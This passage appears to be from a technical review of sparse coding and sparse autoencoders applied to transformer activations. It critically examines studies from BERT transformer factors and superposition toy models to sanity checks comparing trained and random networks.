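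Sparsity alone did not produce the gain, since performance was much worse when Berend averaged the sparse codes for each sense without using mutual information. Dividing the mutual information by −log p(atom, sense) added at least 4 points in every layer. The same scoring rule failed on dense vectors, but they contain negative numbers, so step 3 doesn't give valid probabilities for them. A dense code without negative numbers would have been a fairer control.

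With part-of-speech labels in place of SemCor's sense labels, the same dictionary atoms gave accuracies of 91.8% to 94.6% on four collections of English text, compared with 86.7% to 91.2% for dense averages. In the 2023 study, Berend also mapped vectors from models of 17 other languages into the space of the English BERT and coded them with the English dictionary. The average F-score was 68.5, compared with 67.0 for dense vectors mapped the same way.

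These scores show that the codes make senses easier to read out, but not what any single atom represents, because the method adds up evidence from all the active atoms.

### One dictionary for all layers

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, examined atoms one by one and called them transformer factors. The team included Olshausen and LeCun, and Chen and Olshausen had also worked on the word factors of 2019. Because of the residual connections, the team expected a vector in any layer to contain contributions from all the layers below it, so they learned a single dictionary for the whole 12-layer BERT. With a separate dictionary for each layer, they would have had to match atoms across layers before following one through the network.

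The model is again x = Da + e with no negative coefficients. Training took batches of 200 vectors and repeated two steps:

1. Infer the codes with FISTA, the accelerated form of iterative soft thresholding. It usually converged within 300 steps, but the program ran 1,000 to be safe.
2. Move the dictionary one step towards a lower reconstruction error, with step sizes adapted to the curvature in each direction, and cap the length of each atom at 1.

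Common words would have dominated this process, so Yun and colleagues weighted words inversely by frequency so that all words would contribute about equally. They tried L1 penalties from 0.03 to 3 and chose 0.27. The 200,000 training steps took about two days on one consumer graphics card. After adapting the code to other models, credwood noted in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability* that in practice the original program used every other layer. This fits the published examples, which all come from even-numbered layers.

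The paper omits several numbers needed to judge the dictionary. It says there are typically more atoms than dimensions, but not how many atoms this dictionary had. It also doesn't report the reconstruction error or the average number of active atoms, so it is unclear how much of BERT's activations the factors account for.

### Importance curves

Yun and colleagues measured where in the network a factor appears by averaging its 1,000 largest coefficients in each layer. For some factors, this importance score peaks in the early layers and then slowly declines, while for others it rises gradually and peaks late. The score changes fairly smoothly from layer to layer, which they took as evidence that BERT carries early features through to the end and builds up abstract ones over several layers.

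Residual connections would also tend to produce smooth curves, since neighbouring layers share most of their vector. But the corresponding curves for the individual coordinates of BERT's vectors had no clear pattern, so the result depends on the choice of directions. The score also averages the strongest examples in each layer separately, and these may be different words with different meanings, so a smooth curve doesn't guarantee that the factor represents the same thing in every layer.

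### Word senses

Factors that peak early usually respond to one word or a group of related words. Factor 30, for example, responds to "left". In layer 0, its strongest examples include the left hand, the left wing of a party and people who left. In layer 2, most of its strongest examples use the word in the sense of leaving, and Yun and colleagues describe it as fully disambiguated by layer 4. Other factors respond to "mind" as a noun, to "Park" as a name and to vegetation.

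Some of the published examples don't quite fit these descriptions. In layer 4, the examples for factor 30 include a man who left everything to his son and a government that left thousands unemployed. "Left" is a verb in both, but it doesn't mean departing. The factor for "light" as a noun also responds to "light brown", which Yun and colleagues call a rare exception.

Yun and colleagues tested whether factor 30 could identify when "left" is a verb, using the Brown corpus, in which people had marked every word's part of speech. In layer 0, the factor's average activation was the same for verbs and other uses, as expected, because the input vectors reflect only the word and its position. The two groups separated in layer 2 and more clearly in layer 4. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to the factor's activation in layer 4.

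| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard part-of-speech tagger | 92.7% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| BERT fine-tuned for tagging | 97.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Logistic regression on factor 30 | 97.2% | 95.8% | 96.5% |

One number per occurrence was enough to distinguish the verb from other uses almost perfectly, and sparse coding found the direction without labels. This is good evidence that the factor isn't an artefact of selecting favourable examples.

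The comparison with the other two systems is less informative. Yun and colleagues chose "left" after seeing that a factor responded to it, and they fitted the logistic regression to labels for that word alone, whereas the taggers have to handle every word. They don't mention a held-out test set, although a classifier that only sets a threshold on one number has little room to overfit. The 0.2-point lead over fine-tuned BERT is also small. The same information could be readable in an earlier layer along another direction, so the result doesn't show where BERT disambiguates the word, as they conclude it does.

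### Sentence patterns

Most factors that peak after layer 6 respond to patterns of several words. To measure how consistent they are, Yun and colleagues took the 200 strongest activations in each layer and counted how many matched a written description of the pattern.

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted units, as in "56 inches (140 cm)" | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
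| Institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
| Lists of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Football seasons, as in "2005–06" | 0% | 100% | 85% | 95.5% |
| Something unfortunate happens | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In layers 4 and 6, the factor for converted units responds to brackets and numbers in general, so the full pattern seems to develop from its parts. Nobody would have designed a test for this pattern in advance, which supports Yun and colleagues' case for dictionary learning over probing. Probing means training a classifier to detect a property researchers already have in mind.

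A high percentage is easier to reach when the description is broad, as with "something unfortunate". The percentages also cover only the strongest activations, so they don't show what a factor's weaker activations represent or how often the pattern occurs without activating it. The examples aren't independent either, since the 15 published for a factor about renewing things come from only ten passages.

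Factor 35 seemed to respond to several adjectives in a row. Its strongest example was a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". For a more controlled test, Yun and colleagues edited the sentence and measured the factor again in layer 8.

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
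| A new sentence about a book with three adjectives of praise | 7.9 |
| First three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives, such as "smooth" and "electronic" | 6.2 |
| Most adjectives replaced by an "unknown" marker | 5.3 |
| An unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

They conclude that text closer to the pattern activates the factor more strongly. But the neutral version, which keeps all the consecutive adjectives, scores lower than the version with three of them removed. The factor therefore seems to depend on the language of reviews as well as on grammar, and "consecutive adjectives" is at best part of its meaning.

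### Long-range patterns and LIME

Some late factors respond to patterns that extend over a whole passage. Their importance curves look like those of the sentence patterns, so Yun and colleagues had to separate the two groups by hand. To see which words mattered, they used LIME, a general method for explaining a model's output:

1. Make many copies of the passage, each with several random tokens replaced by the "unknown" marker.
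2. Run every copy through BERT and sparse inference, and record the factor's activation.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the activation from which tokens are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original.
4. Keep the tokens with the largest weights and repeat the procedure with those alone.

Removing a token with a large positive weight lowers the activation. For a factor that responds to the opening of biographies, the name, birth date, family and career all have high weights. Another factor responds to repetition. One of the passages that activate it most strongly contains the song title "Can't Get You Out of My Head" twice, and another repeats a phrase about airline passengers three times. Yun and colleagues suggest that BERT is detecting nearly identical vectors, whatever they represent.

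A linear model can't fully describe such a factor. Suppose the activation is 8 when both copies of a phrase are present and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations of present and absent copies count equally in the fit, the best linear model gives each copy a weight of 4. The resulting map would highlight both copies, but would look the same for a factor that responded to each copy separately.

### Evidence that BERT uses the factors

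By changing the text, the edited sentences and the LIME masks show that certain words cause a factor to activate, which is stronger evidence than a list of examples. But Yun and colleagues never changed a factor inside BERT or measured BERT's output in these experiments. The evidence that BERT uses the factors is therefore limited to correlation and inspection.

A direct test would subtract a factor's contribution (its coefficient times its atom) from the vectors in one layer, run the remaining layers, and check whether BERT's predictions for missing words changed. If removing factor 30 made BERT treat the verb "left" as an adjective, later layers would have to depend on that direction. If nothing changed, the factor might still accurately track the part of speech without later layers using it. The word vectors edited in 2019 could not be tested this way because they had no later layers to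 affect.

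## The argument for applying sparse coding to neural network activations

Yun and colleagues assumed that BERT's vectors are sparse sums of factors, but they had no theory of why training a network to predict words would produce such vectors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, offered the superposition hypothesis, under which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost orthogonal directions. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and dictionary learning succeeds if its atoms match the features' directions.

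The argument for using dictionary learning has four premises and a conclusion, each with roots in an older field.

| Claim | Older field |
|---|---|
| Activations are approximately weighted sums of feature directions | Word embeddings |
| Few features are active at once | Vision science |
| There are more features than dimensions | Overcomplete dictionaries in signal processing |
| The directions overlap little | Compressed sensing |
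| Dictionary learning can therefore recover the directions | Theorems on identifiability |

### Linear sums and sparse features

The evidence that activations are linear sums of features includes word arithmetic, such as "king" − "man" + "woman", and single neurons that respond to one property, such as curves in an image. Elhage and colleagues add that each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so a unit can pick out a feature in one step only if the feature lies along a direction. They think other arrangements are possible but generally inefficient.

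The main objection is that the claim depends on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and worked with one they call slightly circular, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, recall a case in which features did not seem to lie along directions until another researcher described them differently. If researchers can always redefine the features, no experiment alone can refute linearity.

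Bricken and colleagues base the assumption of sparsity on the long-standing idea that many causes in the world are rarely active. They add that the features already found in language models seem highly sparse, although few are known. An experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) gave contrary evidence. If every activation were a sum of about 20 features, the reconstruction error should fall steeply until codes had about 20 active atoms, then level off. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth curve with no such bend. They took this as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition, though noise or a varying number of active features could also smooth the curve.

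### Five features in two dimensions

The toy model gave these premises a mechanism. It is a small network that passes its inputs through a narrow layer and then tries to restore them. With the formula from *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) in the notation used so far, it computes

â = ReLU(WᵀWa + b)

Each entry of a is one feature, which is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The vector Wa in the narrow layer corresponds to the data point x = Da, so the columns of W are the atoms. Training reduces the difference between â and a, and weights errors in some features more heavily than errors in others.

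Elhage and colleagues trained this network with five features and a narrow layer of two dimensions. The outcome depended on how often the features were zero.

| How often each feature is zero | Directions the network learned |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features at right angles, the other three missing |
| 80% of the time | The four most important features as two opposite pairs |
| 90% of the time | All five features as a pentagon |

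The dense case resembles PCA. In the pentagon, suppose the columns have length 1 and one feature is active with value 1. Before the bias, each output equals the cosine between its feature's direction and the active feature's direction, which is 1 for the active feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours to zero and the ReLU removes the negative values, so only the active feature remains. Its value is 0.69 instead of 1, which longer columns could correct.

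An error occurs when two features that are not neighbours are active together. If both have value 1, each of their outputs is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the output for the absent feature between them is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the bias and the ReLU, only the absent feature's output is nonzero, much like the "ghosts" that Földiák described. Two or more features are active in only 8% of inputs if each is independently zero 90% of the time, but in 81% if each is zero half the time. Sparsity therefore makes these errors rare enough for the extra directions to be worth having.

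Elhage and colleagues also trained toy networks that computed absolute values while their features were in superposition. They hypothesised that real networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones. But according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the toy model assumes that concepts are sparse and far outnumber the neurons. The experiment shows that ordinary training can put such features in superposition, but not that language models have them. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what generalises to real networks.

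### Neurons with several meanings

The usual evidence that real networks have more features than dimensions is polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to unrelated things. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to several of them.

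However, polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training networks with sparse activations, in the extreme case with only one neuron active at a time. The neurons still had several meanings, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose one on-or-off neuron has to help predict the next word, and four equally likely features, A to D, each determine a different word. The average prediction loss depends on when the neuron is active:

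- If it is active only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly and has to guess among three words otherwise. The loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If it is active for A and B, the network always guesses between two words. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing overlaps. Polysemantic neurons are consistent with superposition but are weak evidence for it.

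### How much the directions overlap

At most n directions in n-dimensional space can be mutually orthogonal, but the number of almost orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues cite this result, along with compressed sensing, to show that superposition is plausible. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how, in the toy model, interference between features grows as more of them share a space.

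Small overlaps can still be too large for the guarantees given earlier for known dictionaries. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and used an optimiser to push the directions apart. Each feature's cosine with its closest neighbour was still about 0.15 on average. The coherence is at least that large, so the coherence condition covers at most three active features, and their data have 34 on average. Typical codes are easier to recover than the condition suggests, however.

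### Synthetic features and an L1 penalty

Three months after the toy models, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested whether a simple method could recover features in superposition in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a report from the AI safety company Conjecture. To make test data, they drew twice as many random feature directions as there were dimensions and added up a few at a time with random positive coefficients. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

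They then trained an autoencoder with a one-layer ReLU encoder, atoms of length 1 and an L1 penalty on the code. To measure recovery, they found the learned atom closest to each true feature and averaged the cosines:

MMCS = average over true features of (largest cosine with any learned atom)

Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is the average, over the true features, of each feature's largest cosine similarity with any learned atom. If the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the learned atoms are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the largest cosines are 1 and 0.8, so the score is 0.9. Extra atoms, including redundant copies of a feature, do not lower the score.

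The autoencoder recovered the features almost completely when the penalty weight was within a range spanning nearly a factor of ten. It still recovered them well when the dictionary had up to eight times as many atoms as there were features, although larger dictionaries needed a stronger penalty. When the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder reconstructed the data accurately but learned the wrong atoms. The success was a slight surprise because some researchers, including the team, had expected that an autoencoder might reconstruct well without finding the true features.

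The true features of a real network are unknown, so the team looked for other signs that the settings were right:

- Units that never activate, which appeared in the synthetic tests when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong.
- A range of penalty weights over which the reconstruction error hardly changes.
- Agreement between a dictionary and larger ones, on the reasoning that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one.

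The last sign, agreement between dictionaries, is less reliable than it seems because two dictionaries can share a mistake, such as merging two features that often occur together.

None of the signs was clear on a real model, a six-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia. Even the largest dictionaries had no inactive units, the losses showed no obvious peak, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different atoms. The team suggested that the dictionaries might have been too small or the training too short, that the data might contain noise, or that a feature might correspond to a spread of directions instead of a single one. They also very tentatively estimated that the model, whose main vectors had 256 numbers, had more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing that figure because many readers had taken it too seriously, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders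 had not been trained for long enough.

In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's *Minor sparse coding update* used 512 synthetic features, eight times the number of dimensions, and a much smaller transformer with main vectors of 16 numbers. The real and synthetic results now looked much more alike, but it is unclear why, since both the synthetic data and the model had changed. A random sample of 31 atoms from the transformer included one for the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr" and one for the 9 in dates such as 19xx. The researchers labelled six of the 31 as polysemantic or possibly so, including one that responded to both equations and words about the brain.

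### Comparing autoencoders with PCA, ICA and neurons

Cunningham, Sharkey and colleagues applied the method to two published language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They worked mainly on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Their autoencoder had tied weights.

They scored each atom automatically in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads five passages that strongly activate the atom and writes a description.
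2. GPT-3.5 uses the description to predict the atom's activation on each token of ten other passages, half of them strongly activating and half random.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

They compared the autoencoder's atoms with random directions, single coordinates of the residual stream, principal components and independent components (ICA), using 150 from each method. The autoencoder's atoms scored highest for interpretability in the early layers, but ICA scored about as well in layer 4, and the autoencoder had hardly any advantage left in the final layer. ICA also ran on less data because it converged slowly. Single coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions, as one would expect if the residual stream, like a word embedding, has no preferred axes.

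The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five atoms in layer 1 averaged 0.31 and ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. Dictionaries with fewer atoms than dimensions scored about as well per atom as overcomplete ones, so the result supports looking for sparse directions more than the claim that features outnumber dimensions.

The second test altered the model. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues ran it on the same sentence with another name in place of "Bob" and recorded the codes of both versions. They then changed selected coefficients in the original run to their values in the other:

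x′ = x + Σ (new coefficient − old coefficient) × atom

They needed fewer and smaller changes to bring the model's predictions close to those for the other sentence when they used the autoencoder's atoms than when they used principal components. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which links the advantage to sparsity. They did not run the same test with ICA.

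They also reduced individual coefficients. Suppressing an atom that responded to apostrophes mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token. This shows that later computation depends on the atom's direction, which Yun and colleagues had not tested in this way on BERT. The full dictionary still missed a lot of the information the model uses. Replacing the vectors in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, from 25 to 40.

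### A deliberately weak solver

Bricken and colleagues used an autoencoder to decompose the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into between 512 and 131,072 atoms. They had first tried several classical dictionary learning methods and reported significant problems with overfitting.

One reason was scale. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors, and more data seemed to make the atoms sharper and easier to interpret. Few classical methods could have handled that much data at the time, although DB-KSVD later used alternating minimisation to process millions of vectors in minutes.

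The other reason was that iterative methods might be "too strong". Exact sparse inference is NP-hard, and the network is certainly not solving NP-hard problems to read its own activations, so a powerful search might find features that are present in the vectors but that the network cannot use. An autoencoder's encoder has much the same form as a transformer's feed-forward layer, so it should be about as good at extracting features as that layer is.

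This argument is reasonable for the next layer but weaker for a deep network. NP-hardness only describes the worst case, and several layers could carry out a few rounds of inhibition, which correct some of a one-layer encoder's errors. A weak encoder also has an amortisation gap, so it may miss features that the network uses.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a different problem with stronger solvers. On their artificial data, autoencoders with a matching pursuit encoder reconstructed the activations well by exploiting overlap between features, without learning the true features. This result supports the concern about overfitting, but not the specific one that a strong solver would find real features that the network can't read.

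### What carried over from sparse coding

The autoencoders of 2023 kept several features from sparse coding: the weighted sum of atoms, the squared error, a penalty on the coefficients and a control on the atoms' length. Bricken and colleagues also reset inactive units to match data points that the dictionary represented poorly, similar to how K-SVD replaces atoms that few points use. The table compares their work with Olshausen and Field's experiment on photographs.

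| | Photographs, 1996 | One-layer transformer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the data | 256 | 512 |
| Atoms | 192 | 512 to 131,072 |
| Training examples | 400,000 | 8 billion |
| How the code is computed | Iterative search for each patch | One pass through a trained encoder |
| Test beyond reconstruction | Comparison with recorded cells | Changing a feature and observing the output |

The last row matters most for interpretation. Researchers can change one coefficient and rerun a trained network to see how its output changes, whereas Olshausen and Field could not remove an atom from the causes of a photograph and see how the scene changed. The autoencoder's training objective does not include the activations' effect on the network's output, so researchers can use that effect as an independent check on the atoms.

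### Readable features in random networks

If sparse, readable atoms were evidence of what a network has learned, they should be rare in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on activations from the ordinary models and from versions with random weights. As a control, they also gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so that repeated words had no consistent representation.

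A language model wrote a description of each atom, then judged whether the marked tokens in a passage had activated that atom. Atoms from random and trained networks had similar scores in many settings, while the control was close to chance. Measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

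The sparsity of text may explain much of this. A word such as "serendipitous" appears rarely, so the input is already sparse, and a random network may largely preserve that structure. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random networks add sparse structure of their own. They note that earlier work on chess models found far better features in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, so sparsity in the input may not correspond to meaning.

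The atoms from trained and random networks did differ in content. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each atom's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In trained networks this spread increased in later layers, as expected if later features are more abstract. In random networks it tended to stay low, because many atoms responded to only one or a few tokens. A description such as "the word 'parking'" can therefore be accurate without describing anything the network learned in training. Random atoms likewise gave sharply peaked coefficients when applied to photographs.

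Other measures distinguish trained networks from random ones better. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that autoencoders on a trained Pythia-1B clearly beat those on a random version at predicting known concepts from a few coefficients, but did only slightly better on automated descriptions. On one test of how selectively atoms affect a classifier, the random network scored higher. These tests were not designed to compare different networks, so each result is hard to interpret on its own.

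In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but randomized parts of the autoencoder. In some versions, they froze the encoder or the atoms at random values. In another, they let the atoms change during training but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
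|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few coefficients | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing a targeted fact in the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version with movable atoms is less random than it sounds, because an atom at the limit of 0.8 can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature orthogonal to its starting direction. An atom about 53 degrees from a true feature would still be a poor estimate of it, yet the scores are barely lower.

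Korznikov and colleagues also tested recovery directly, with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at once. When some features were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs each recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none. The data were difficult, since the approximate formula for phase transitions implies that L1 minimisation typically fails here with more than about 14 active features, even when given the true dictionary. But TopK's success shows that the features were learnable, so explaining most of the variance was poor evidence that the other designs had found them.

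Sparse, readable atoms thus show that activations contain structure that a short description can capture. They do not show that training created that structure or that the network computes with those directions. Altering a feature provides stronger evidence, because it can show that the output depends on a direction. But the last row of the table suggests that edits can work even when the atoms are far from the true ones, since a change along any direction that overlaps with a feature also partly changes that feature.
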